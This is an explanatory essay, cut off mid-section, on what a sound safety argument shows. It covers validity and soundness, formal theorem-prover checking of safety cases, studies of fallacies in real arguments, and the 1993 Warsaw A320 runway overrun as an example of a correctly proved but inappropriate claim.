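# Whether a sound safety argument shows that a system is safe

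## What do "valid", "sound" and "safe" mean in a safety argument?

A safety case is a document that sets out evidence about a system and argues from it, step by step, that people can use the system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and since about 2024 researchers and developers have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI systems. "Assurance case" is the wider term, covering any critical property, such as security. The safety argument is the part of the document that links the evidence to the claim of safety. The top claim is the statement that everything else in the argument supports.

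One widely quoted definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which engineers usually cite as Defence Standard 00-56. The standard requires a contractor to produce a structured argument and a body of evidence that make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a stated use in a stated environment. Logicians give "valid" an exact meaning, but the standard uses the word differently. Whether a system counts as "safe" depends on how much harm somebody is prepared to allow, and to whom.

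Engineers need safety arguments because testing alone cannot settle whether a critical system is safe. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of passenger aircraft. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of the type, which means about one failure in a billion flying hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for the same number again without one is only about even. Showing by testing alone that a system is reliable enough would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. The rest of the confidence has to come from reasons to think that the design is good.

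Industries used to leave those reasons unstated. DO-178C, the current guidelines for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, but *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that it doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. In a safety case, the developer has to write that explanation down, where other people can challenge it.

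### A small example

Suppose that a factory wants to run a new gas furnace. Its engineers have found two hazards: the furnace can overheat, and if the flame goes out, unburnt gas can collect and explode. They state what they mean by "safe". The furnace is safe when every hazard to the people who work there is under control, and a hazard is under control when the device that guards against it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Their case has this shape:

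- Top claim: the furnace is safe to run in this factory.
- Subclaim: overheating is under control. Evidence: records of 30,000 tests in which the controller shut the furnace down above 500 degrees every time.
- Subclaim: gas build-up is under control. Evidence: records of 30,000 tests in which the gas valve closed every time the flame went out.

A real case may have hundreds of claims, and engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation, defined in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), shows claims as goals that branch down through further goals to the evidence. In the Claims, Argument, Evidence notation of the British consultancy Adelard, a separate node between a claim and its support explains why the support is sufficient.

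A developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to build, buy, license or release the system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe this process for AI companies in *Safety cases for frontier AI* and add that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews and decides. Reviewers work from the existing case rather than rebuild it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they check that the developers have done their job, commission independent analyses where they see a need, and have to be confident in accepting or rejecting the system.

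### Valid and sound

The premises of a deductive argument, if true, guarantee its conclusion, while those of an inductive argument only make it more likely. The furnace tests support their subclaims inductively. Even if the controller failed once in every 10,000 demands, the chance of it passing 30,000 tests in a row would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about one in twenty. So a controller slightly worse than the engineers' limit could produce the same perfect record.

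An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true, whatever the words in it mean. The furnace case as it stands fails this test. Two hazards are under control, but nothing in the case rules out a third. The engineers can repair it with one more premise:

1. Overheating is under control.
2. Gas build-up is under control.
3. Overheating and gas build-up, alone or in combination, are the only hazards that the furnace poses to the people who work there.
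4. Therefore every hazard to those people is under control, which is what "safe" means in this case.

This argument is valid, and it would still be valid if it were about a lift with two hazards. Suppose the furnace also leaks carbon monoxide into the hall and nobody has noticed. Premise 3 is then false, and the conclusion may well be false too, although the argument is still valid. The conclusion could still be true by luck, if a reliable fan that the safety case never mentions clears the gas. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so the furnace argument is valid but unsound.

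Premise 3 is a side-claim, an added premise that states why the subclaims of a step suffice for the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby want one wherever a step needs it, because if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above, then either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the missing part may include a safety flaw. The uncertainty remains after the side-claim is added, but the engineers have now asserted in writing that there is no third hazard. A reviewer can ask how they looked for one without first having to notice that they had passed over the possibility.

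Not everyone in the field started from deductive logic. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, trace Adelard's approach to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose scheme covers legal and aesthetic arguments as well as scientific ones. In this scheme, a claim rests on grounds, a "warrant" justifies the step from the grounds to the claim, and "backing" supports the warrant. Rushby calls Toulmin's influence unfortunate because it gives up the separation between an argument's form and its subject. In deductive logic, if A implies B and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B are about. This separation lets a reviewer check the logic mechanically and spend the remaining effort on the premises.

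In the same 2015 report, however, Rushby still described a safety case as an inductive argument that cannot give unequivocal proof. His later work with Bloomfield (who was also one of the Adelard authors) requires every reasoning step to be deductive, and accepts premises that are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. This only moves some of the doubt from the step between the premises and the conclusion into the premises themselves, and nobody in this dispute thinks that the doubt goes away. The newer approach seems better for a reviewer, since every doubt is then about a written premise.

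### How the safety literature uses the words

When the Ministry of Defence asks for a valid case, "valid" seems to mean something like "well founded and still in force", though that is an inference from usage, because the standard's table of definitions has no entry for the word. The Ministry cannot mean logical validity, because a contractor could satisfy that demand with premises that were all false. The standard also requires contractors to review and update their safety cases so that they "remain valid". Replacing a valve can make a premise about the valve false without affecting the argument's logical validity.

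*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) quotes the Ministry's definition, sets aside "compelling" and "comprehensible" because they seem subjective, and prefers "sound" to "valid" as the overall test. The Ministry also uses "sound", requiring contractors to show that their arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy". It must mean the word in its everyday sense, because evidence such as a test record has no premises or conclusion and so cannot be sound in the logician's sense.

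Rushby's own definition of "sound" also differs from the logician's. He calls a case sound when its evidence passes some threshold of credibility and its justification is indefeasible, which in practice means that nobody can imagine new information that would overturn it. He deliberately leaves truth out of the definition because only an omniscient being could check for it. Bloomfield and Rushby later return to the textbook definition, which requires true premises, but concede that "as fallible humans, we cannot know" that the premises are true, so assessors can reach only a very well-supported belief.

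A case that has passed this kind of assessment is more exactly called "judged sound". Its argument is valid and reviewers have accepted its premises as well supported, but the premises may still be false. The furnace case could easily be judged sound even though premise 3 is false. For a side-claim like premise 3, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that somebody diligently carried out a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The factory's engineers might have done that and still missed the carbon monoxide.

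### What a sound argument leaves open

If a safety argument is sound in the logician's sense, its conclusion is true as worded. This follows from the definitions, so general scepticism about paperwork does not refute it. The open questions are whether anyone knows that the premises are true, whether the conclusion as worded matches what people mean by "safe", and whether the risk it permits is acceptable.

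Whether an argument is sound depends on the world as well as the argument, and no document can guarantee it. Reviewers of the furnace case see test records and a hazard analysis, but neither proves that there is no third hazard. Even using the test records as evidence relies on premises that are easy to overlook. In a worked example in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, Rushby supplements the test results with a description of how engineers chose the tests, and with version records to confirm that the software they tested is the software in use. If the factory tested one version of the controller and installed another, the 30,000 clean tests were of a version that is not in use.

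The top claim can define safety too narrowly even when every premise is true. The furnace engineers defined safety in terms of the people who work in the factory. If fumes harm the neighbours, the top claim can still be true, but the neighbours will not call the furnace safe. Official definitions also differ in which harms they count. In the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), an earlier edition of the defence standard, "safe" covered material loss or damage as well as death and injury. The 2023 edition leaves out property damage that harms no one. A system that might wreck an empty building could therefore meet the later definition but not the earlier one, on the same facts and evidence. Proving the top claim does not show that the claim, the description of the system and the assumed context are appropriate for the decision at hand.

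Every definition of a safety case also leaves room for some harm. Bishop and colleagues write "adequately safe", the Safety-Critical Systems Club "acceptably safe", and Buhl and colleagues "safe enough". The furnace engineers allowed one failure in 10,000 demands. If each device has to act once a day, it would fail about once in 27 years, which may seem tolerable for a single furnace. But a company with a hundred such furnaces could expect between three and four failures of each kind of device every year. Buhl and colleagues, in their sketch of an AI safety case, count the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. A sound argument could show that a system's risk is below that threshold, but it would need a further premise to show that the threshold is the right one.

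An author can write that further premise into the case. The Ministry of Defence in effect invites this by defining "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". A sound argument that a system is safe in this sense would establish that the remaining harm is acceptable, but only because one of its premises already sets what is acceptable, and somebody would still have to know that this premise was true. Under the Ministry's standard, that judgement belongs to an "accountable person" rather than the contractor who writes the case. Only this person, who has the authority to take safety decisions, can judge whether a risk is tolerable.

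## What does a formal check of a safety argument establish?

A computer can check whether the conclusion of a safety argument follows from its premises if someone first translates the argument into a formal language. Each claim becomes a string of symbols, and a program called a theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion from the premises using fixed rules of logic. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, translated an example small enough to follow line by line.

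### Holloway's control system in symbols

The example comes from Michael Holloway of NASA, who had used it to compare ways of writing down safety cases. It concerns a control system with three hazards, which Holloway called H1, H2 and H3 but did not describe. The argument is that the system is acceptably safe because its developers eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard they identified and built the software to the right "integrity levels". An integrity level sets how strict the development process must be, and worse hazards require higher levels.

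In plain English, and with only H2 spelled out, Rushby's premises are these:

1. If the document that defends the choice of claim is good, then the claim is appropriate for this system in this context.
2. If the hazard analysis is good, then H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards, and H2 is catastrophic.
3. A catastrophic hazard may have a probability of at most one in a million per year, and the software that guards against it must reach integrity level 5.
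4. If the fault tree analysis of H2 is good, then H2 has a probability of at most one in a million per year. (In a fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.)
5. If the record of how the software was built is good, then the software has reached level 5 for H2.
6. The system handles a hazard if the hazard's probability and the software's integrity level both meet the requirements for a hazard of that severity.
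7. If the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard in the set, then the system is safe.
8. All of these documents are good.

Premises 1 and 8 imply that the claim is appropriate, and premises 2 and 8 give the set of three hazards. Premises 3, 4, 5 and 8 show that H2 meets both requirements, so by premise 6 the system handles it. H1 and H3 have similar premises, which rest on a mathematical proof about the design for H1 and another fault tree for H3. Premise 7 then yields the conclusion "safe". PVS, a theorem prover from Rushby's institute, SRI International, can check the argument in seconds and list the premises that the proof needed.

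Most of the terms in this proof are undefined. Rushby writes the result of premise 1 as `appropriate(claim, system, context)` and calls `appropriate` an "uninterpreted" predicate, which means the prover has no information about it beyond the premises. The same goes for `handles` and `safe`. If somebody replaced `safe` with `blue` throughout, the same steps would prove that the system is blue.

The claim therefore counts as appropriate only because a reviewer has added the line `good_doc(approp_claim_doc)` to the premises. Rushby uses `good_doc` to record a human judgement that a document is adequate. He concedes that the deduction from this line is trivial, but thinks it worth having because it records that the document exists, what it supports and that somebody approved it. The proof does not show how a reviewer should judge whether a claim is appropriate.

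The limit of one in a million is just a premise, like the furnace engineers' one failure in 10,000 demands. The proof would still go through if the developers relaxed the limit to one in a hundred, but it would fail if they tightened it to one in ten million, because the fault tree only shows that the probability of H2 is at most one in a million. Rushby also doubts the integrity levels, writing later in the same paper that there is "no clear justification" for matching them to failure probabilities. This casts doubt on what level 5 implies about risk but doesn't affect the proof.

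### A hazard that nobody listed

Suppose that the control system has a fourth hazard that the analysts never thought of, like the carbon monoxide in the furnace example. For instance, radio interference from nearby equipment can freeze it. The reviewers still read and approved a careful hazard analysis, so all eight premises and the proof are unchanged. Premise 7 covers only the hazards in the set, and premise 2 defines that set as having three members. The prover therefore still derives "safe", even though the system can freeze without warning.

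At least one premise must be false, and which one depends on what "good" means. If it means that the reviewers approved the document, then premise 8 is true and premise 2 is false. The reverse holds if it means that the hazard analysis found every hazard. Rushby's explanation is closer to the first reading, because `good_doc` represents the reviewers' agreement that the document establishes the list. A team that uses his method should settle the meaning in advance, because a reviewer who signs vouches for much more on the second reading.

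Rushby considered a different formalisation, with a large set of possible hazards and a test that picks out the real ones. He decided against it because it would suggest that an objective set of possible hazards exists. He argues that there is no such set, so the formal argument should openly use a list based on human judgement.

Three years later, Rushby (2013) returned to the example in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*. The paper first proves the system safe with the three hazards. It then imagines sceptical reviewers who worry that H2 and H3 might occur together in the system, which has a primary and a secondary protection system. The developers respond by adding the joint event as a fourth hazard, H23, and a premise that a system which handles H2 and H3 separately also handles H23. The proof succeeds again. In this story, people found the missing hazard after the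 proof had already succeeded without it.

The reviewers doubt the new premise too. Rushby lets them explore such doubts by attaching a switch to each premise. He calls the switch a defeater, meaning a doubt that would undermine the premise if correct. When the reviewers switch the new premise off, the proof fails. The developers then add evidence that a similar system has handled a similar hazard, and the proof succeeds. The reviewers question the similarity and switch that premise off as well, and the proof fails again. They finally accept that at least one of the two doubtful premises holds, even if they cannot tell which, and the proof succeeds.

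The only change between the last failure and the last success is that the reviewers agree to one more statement. Nobody adds new evidence, so the final proof is less impressive than it may look. But the exercise does show why a formal check is useful. From each failure, the reviewers learn that the conclusion depends on the premise they have just removed, which would be hard to work out by reading a case of several thousand pages.

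Rushby also warns about premises that contradict each other, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If the developers added the list of four hazards but forgot to delete the list of three, a prover could derive both that the system is safe and that it is unsafe. A successful proof is therefore worth little until the premises have been checked for consistency, which Rushby also wants software to do.

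### Errors of form and errors of content

In the control-system example, the false premise is easy to identify once somebody knows about the fourth hazard. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) gives an example in which every premise looks true, using a three-line program in Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. The facts are that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. The rule is that a thing is next to whatever its kind is next to. The Desert Bank is a fictional financial institution, but Prolog concludes that it is next to a river.

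Graydon calls the premises true, and each one is true in the sense a reader would naturally give it. But no single sense of "bank" makes both premises true. If a bank is a financial institution, banks are not generally next to rivers, and if a bank is the side of a river, the Desert Bank isn't one. So the argument is valid but unsound. A person sees the mistake at once, but the program can't detect it because it has only the word's spelling, which is the same in both premises.

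The furnace engineers could make the same mistake with less obvious words. Suppose that "shut down" means the burner is off in their test report, but means the main gas valve is closed in the maintenance manual. The report states that the controller shuts the furnace down above 500 degrees, and the manual states that no gas enters a furnace that is shut down. Both statements are true in their own documents, and together they prove that no gas enters an overheated furnace. If the controller turns off the burner but leaves the valve open, that conclusion is false and dangerous.

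Logicians call this mistake equivocation and class it as an informal fallacy, an error that nobody can detect from the form of the argument alone. A formal fallacy is an error in the form itself, so it remains visible when meaningless symbols replace the words. For example, an engineer might reason that if a gas valve works, it will pass its tests, and that since it has passed, it works. This is the formal fallacy of affirming the consequent. A valve with a rare fault could also pass, so a theorem prover could not derive the conclusion from these premises.

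The engineer could make the prover accept the argument by adding a false premise, that any valve that passes these tests works. Graydon gives a similar example from software, in which someone asserts the rule that a program that passes code review and unit tests will meet its deadlines. A prover can apply that rule correctly, but it takes a person who understands software timing to see that the rule is wrong.

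Graydon and Rushby disagree about how much work a formal check would save reviewers of the premises. Rushby argues that once the logic is known to be correct, reviewers can concentrate on each piece of evidence and each assumption in isolation. Graydon replies that they must also look at how the argument uses each premise. He gives the example of measurements of a program's running time made on the assumption that nothing interrupts it. Even if the measurements are accurate, they mislead if the argument applies them to a program that other tasks interrupt.

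The Desert Bank example seems to settle this point in Graydon's favour. Two reviewers who each checked one of the facts would both have approved, and only a reviewer who read the facts together would have noticed the problem. Common definitions would help. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an industry standard for representing these arguments, has a part for defining the terms that claims use. If the furnace engineers had to choose one definition of "shut down", one of their two statements would become visibly false, but somebody would still have to reread both with that definition in mind.

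### The errors that reviewers found in real arguments

The practical value of a formal check depends on which errors real safety arguments contain. The best-known evidence comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could analyse. The three arguments concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a radioactive waste store in Switzerland's Opalinus Clay rock formation, and the running of European airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers independently marked whatever reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a list of 45 instances.

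| Kind of fallacy | What goes wrong | Aircraft spacing | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The evidence does not bear on the claim it is meant to support | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | Something the claim needs is missing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
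| Hasty inductive generalisation | A general claim rests on too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The evidence supports a different claim | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | The parts have a property, so the whole is assumed to have it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All kinds | | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The aircraft-spacing case, for instance, included the claim that there was sufficient direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four premises was relevant to that claim. The others stated that the planners had specified various aspects of the training, which they could have done even if the training was badly designed. In the whole-airspace case, one argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both reviewers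 caught that mistake.

The two reviewers agreed on little else. Judging by the tallies, both flagged only eight of the 45 instances. Part of the gap arose because 15 of the 16 cases of wrong reasons concerned one inference that the argument used repeatedly, and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few. But even without those 16 cases, both reviewers flagged only four of the remaining 29. In the aircraft-spacing case, each reviewer marked two passages as ambiguous, with no overlap.

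Rushby cites this study as a sign that human review is "not particularly reliable" and that mechanical support could make it more precise. Graydon finds that none of the same seven kinds of fallacy is strictly formal. On his account, a prover would have passed over most of these errors or moved them into the premises. A prover cannot determine how two regions of airspace interact, what evidence is missing, or whether a course specification has anything to do with the quality of the course. The study does show that human reviewers miss errors, as Rushby says, but most of those errors were of a kind that a prover would also miss.

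Still, the study cannot show that formal errors are rare in safety cases in general. It covered only three arguments. Two were preliminary, and the reviewers read only their main diagrams, nine pages for one and two pages for the other. The arguments were also informal. An English argument that only makes its conclusion likely has no exact logical form to get wrong, so formal fallacies could hardly appear in it. Such fallacies might become more common if engineers began to write strictly deductive cases. Greenwell and colleagues left formal fallacies out of the checklist they built from their results, partly because a machine can find them in a purely deductive argument.

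Translating an argument into deductive form might also expose errors of content indirectly. To make the step about flight training valid, its author would have had to write down a premise such as "if the planners have specified the training, its design is valid", and a reviewer would probably object to it. A prover that lists the premises a proof needed would also reveal a red herring, since the irrelevant material would not be on the list. Graydon allows that formalisation might force people to state such premises. But side-claims in ordinary English do the same, so this part of the benefit doesn't require symbols or a theorem prover.

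### The dispute over whether formal checking is worth its cost

Rushby argues for mechanical checking because the argument for a real system is very large but made of simple steps, which a computer can check better than a person. He proposes a thought experiment in which someone changes a sound safety case slightly so that it becomes unsound, and asks how confident anyone can be that a human reviewer would find the change. He also reports that theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in his own arguments that he had considered "cast iron". If software checked the logic, experts would have more time for the parts that need expertise, such as judging whether the hazard analysis is any good.

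Another reason Rushby gives is precision. Many systems that have spare components to survive a failure fail anyway, because a component breaks in a way the designers had not assumed. An informal argument can leave that assumption vague, but a formal proof that the spare components work has to state exactly how many components may fail and in what ways. Engineers can then estimate how likely it is that reality will be worse. Formalising the control system example brought a similar benefit. As soon as Rushby began to translate the full prose version, before the prover had checked anything, he noticed that the paragraph on integrity levels did not connect properly with the rest of the argument.

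Formalising a safety argument costs money, and Graydon warns that it could also make systems less safe. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all use safety cases, often for years after the system enters service, and many of them cannot read formal logic. Safety would suffer if they misunderstood the argument and, as a result, made more dangerous mistakes than the prover prevented.

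Graydon looked for evidence that formalising safety and security arguments brings a benefit. He searched four digital libraries, selected 72 papers by title and abstract to examine in full, and kept the 20 that proposed or discussed formalising such arguments. Eleven of these proposed putting some or all of an argument's content into symbolic logic, but only one of the eleven offered support for the claim that real arguments contain errors a machine could catch. It cited Greenwell and colleagues, whose list of errors includes no strictly formal ones. None of the 20 papers gave substantial evidence of a benefit. One mentioned that some industrial partners saw no use in the formal part of a security argument and wanted to go straight to the informal part.

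Graydon selected the papers alone and, when a search returned many results, looked at no more than the first 60, so he may have missed some papers. But he was looking for the kinds of proposal that existed, and a strong demonstration of benefit would probably have come up in the papers he read. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis. Rushby wrote in 2010 that checking is worthwhile only if faulty logic is a real danger in safety cases, that he did not know whether it was, and that the most important next step was to run experiments.

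In one experiment Graydon sketched, one group of volunteers would review an argument for informal fallacies only, and another would review it for both formal and informal fallacies. The difference in time would show how much effort a prover could save, and the number of formal fallacies the second group missed would show how many more a prover could catch. Other trials would measure how long it takes to formalise an argument and how well people from different professions understand the result. These trials don't seem especially difficult to run. Greenwell and colleagues had already planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers, though those were meant to test their checklist of fallacies.

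No experiment of this kind seems to have been published as of 2026, although a small or obscure one could exist. Researchers have mostly built better tools instead. Nemouchi and colleagues put a safety-case language inside the theorem prover Isabelle and tried it on part of the security case for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area using tokens and fingerprints. The tool reports an error if an author links a claim to one that doesn't exist. In *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* (2021), Viger, Murphy and colleagues turn informal claims into statements for the prover Lean, generate proofs that the subclaims suffice, and demonstrate the method on two safety cases from the literature. These demonstrations show that the tools can handle realistic material, but they don't compare how reviewers perform with and without the tools.

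The people who build these tools often acknowledge the tools' limits. Nemouchi and colleagues accept that somebody has to confirm informally that a formal model matches the real system. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) concludes for the same reason that safety cases "can never be fully formalised". *Trusta* (2023), which describes a tool that uses automatic solvers to check the steps of an argument, still calls the available tools immature. For earlier work on the benefits of formalisation, *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) cites Graydon's survey, which was nine years old by then.

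Some newer work looks for errors of content. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), from the group behind Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, notes that most tools automate checks of an argument's structure and cannot fully assess whether it makes sense. The group adds rules that represent common-sense knowledge, and software uses them to look for inconsistent or inadequate claims. Such a tool could catch the Desert Bank mistake if it had a rule that no financial institution is the side of a river. The confusion between the two meanings of "shut down" would be harder to catch, because someone would have to anticipate it to write the rule. Other work, including *LLMs as Judges* (2025), tries using language models as reviewers.

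Any experiment should also look for a harm that Strigini (2004) described in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, drawing on his own experience. He had worked with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one statement depends on the probabilities of others. Small networks helped him and others find mistakes in their reasoning. But people also built models too complex for them to check or even understand, and he warned that results influence decisions even when everyone knows they are untrustworthy. A proof of "safe" could have the same effect. Reviewers who know that a prover has passed the argument might read the hazard analysis less critically, and that is where the error lay in the control-system example. A trial could test this by giving two groups the same case with the same missing hazard and telling only one group that a computer had verified the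 logic.

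## Can a proved safety claim be the wrong claim?

A safety claim can be true and correctly proved but still be wrong for the decision it is used to make. Appropriateness is the match between the claim, the system description, the assumed context and that decision. A manager choosing between two gas furnaces for the same factory hall can reasonably rely on a claim that covers only the factory's workers, but a town council deciding whether to allow the furnace next to a school cannot rely on the same claim, even though the furnace, evidence and proof are unchanged.

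The match can fail if any of these four things changes. For example, the description is out of date if the factory fits a new burner, and the context has changed if it starts running the furnace at night with nobody in the hall. In the control-system proof, a reviewer had to vouch for the match, and Rushby expects the reasons for accepting it to come from precedent, legislation, experience and judgement.

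### Why a proof cannot settle it

Engineers would still need judgement if they defined what makes a claim appropriate. They might call a claim appropriate if it implies every requirement on an agreed list, and a theorem prover could check the implication. But somebody would have to judge whether the list contains the right requirements. A second list, written to check the first, would raise the same question.

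A proof also cannot connect its symbols to the world. People have to do that by looking at furnaces and at how engineers use the words, as with the two meanings of "shut down".

Cliff Jones, who helped create the early formal specification method VDM at IBM's Vienna laboratory, made the same point about software. Bloomfield and Rushby quote his remark that, even in theory, one can prove only that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the specification does something useful, he wrote, "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". His view carries some weight because he spent his career promoting mathematical methods. Engineers can still be right or wrong about whether a specification is appropriate, and they can learn about this from users, trials and accident records.

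A safety case can also leave unclear whether anyone has checked that its description of the system matches the real one. In Goal Structuring Notation, authors attach "context" boxes to their claims, and a typical box reads "Control System Definition". Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, points out that such a box could mean at least three things. It could assert that the system in operation matches the definition, identify which system the argument is about, or refer the reader to a document for details. Only the first is a claim that could be false. If the author means the second and the reader assumes the first, each may think that somebody has compared the document with the real system when nobody has.

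Graydon examines one remedy, proposed by Hawkins and colleagues, in which authors should argue separately that each piece of context is appropriate and trustworthy. A list of hazards, for example, has to suit the system, its application and its surroundings. Graydon objects that the proposal doesn't define "appropriate" or "trustworthy" in a way that can be tested. He reads it as requiring that each item be what its label would normally mean and have every property the argument needs. That is clearer, but a reviewer still has to work out which properties those are.

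### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, and 51 of the other 68 people on board were seriously injured. The official inquiry's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft's logic delayed its braking.

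An A320 has three main ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in flight, so the designers locked them until the aircraft was on the ground. The computer had no direct way to tell, and the designers defined "on the ground" using quantities that it could measure:

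- The ground spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).
- The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes had a separate condition that depended on wheel speed.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They also leaned the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The extra speed kept some lift in the wings, and the left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along the runway. The pilots had already selected full reverse thrust, but they could not override the lock.

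The spoilers were fully up two seconds after the left leg touched down, and the reversers reached full power about three seconds after that. The wheel brakes took about four seconds to start working, and then the tyres slid on the layer of water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

The Warsaw commission blamed the crew's decisions more than the lock. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission listed the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor, along with a manual that gave too little information about how much runway a fast landing needs.

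A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft might just have stayed on the runway if it had braked without delay. Between the left leg's contact and the end of the runway, it lost 82 knots in about 22 seconds, a deceleration of 1.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, an aircraft braking from its first contact would have needed about 1,990 of the 2,030 metres ahead of it. The true figure could be higher or lower, because reversers and spoilers work better at high speed, while wheel brakes grip less when the wings still carry some of the weight.

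### The property that held and the need it missed

The textbook section *Safety requirements* describes Warsaw as a case in which the braking software had no errors and operated according to an incomplete specification. The commission did not put it in those words, but its findings fit that description. It found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers came into action once the stated conditions were met. Whether the landing counts as a failure of the logic depends on which claim somebody wanted to prove:

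| Possible top claim | What happened at Warsaw |
|---|---|
| The reversers deploy only when both main shock absorbers are compressed | The claim held throughout the landing |
| The reversers never deploy in the air | The claim held |
| The reversers are available whenever the aircraft is on the runway | The claim failed for about nine seconds, unless "on the runway" requires weight on both main legs |
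| The aircraft can stop on the runway after any landing that its manuals allow | The landing did not test the claim, because the tailwind was above the limit |

The first claim is the easiest to prove because it mentions only things that the software can sense and control. It supports the second claim if a compressed shock absorber always means that the aircraft is on the ground. The third claim needs the converse assumption, that an aircraft on the ground always has compressed shock absorbers, and this was false at Warsaw. These similar assumptions address different hazards, reverse thrust in flight for the first and running off the runway for the second.

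Daniel Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, uses the accident to argue that engineers should state critical properties in terms of the physical world. In a radiotherapy machine, the critical property is that the patient doesn't receive too much radiation, and a correct calculation of the beam settings is several steps away from that. He argues that if the Airbus's designers had written "on the ground" in their requirement, they might have looked harder at the assumption that their measurements meant the same thing. In his account, which he calls simplified, the reversers depend on the wheels turning, whereas in the commission's they depend on the load on the shock absorbers. His argument applies equally to load, which is also only a substitute for being on the ground.

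Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, had given this way of thinking an exact form. He used three descriptions. R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, which covers only what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world. E describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The engineers' task is to show that R follows from E and S together:

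E, S ⊢ R

S might be the claim that the reversers are available exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed, and E the claim that both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway. Together they imply R, the claim that the reversers are available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway. The reasoning is valid and the machine satisfied S, but E was false.

If the top claim is only S, the argument can be sound and the fault lies in the choice of claim. If the top claim is R, the same fault becomes a false premise, which a reviewer can find by asking a landing-gear engineer whether E is true. Making the claim about the world instead of the machine therefore turns part of the question of whether the claim is appropriate into a question about evidence. Part of the original question always remains, because R is also a choice. For example, having reversers available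 on the runway doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stop before the end of it.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's account of the braking systems into a formal notation and found that this helped to identify ambiguities and gaps. But a complete and consistent manual could still define "on the ground" poorly. A lower load threshold would have released the reversers sooner at Warsaw, but it might also have released them during a bounce, just before the aircraft rose again. Choosing between these dangers takes knowledge of how aircraft land and how bad each outcome would be.

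### How a claim can miss

Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, separate the claim that a design meets its specification from the claim that the specification rules out the relevant hazards. Formal proof works best for the first claim. The second can be wrong in several ways, which need different checks.

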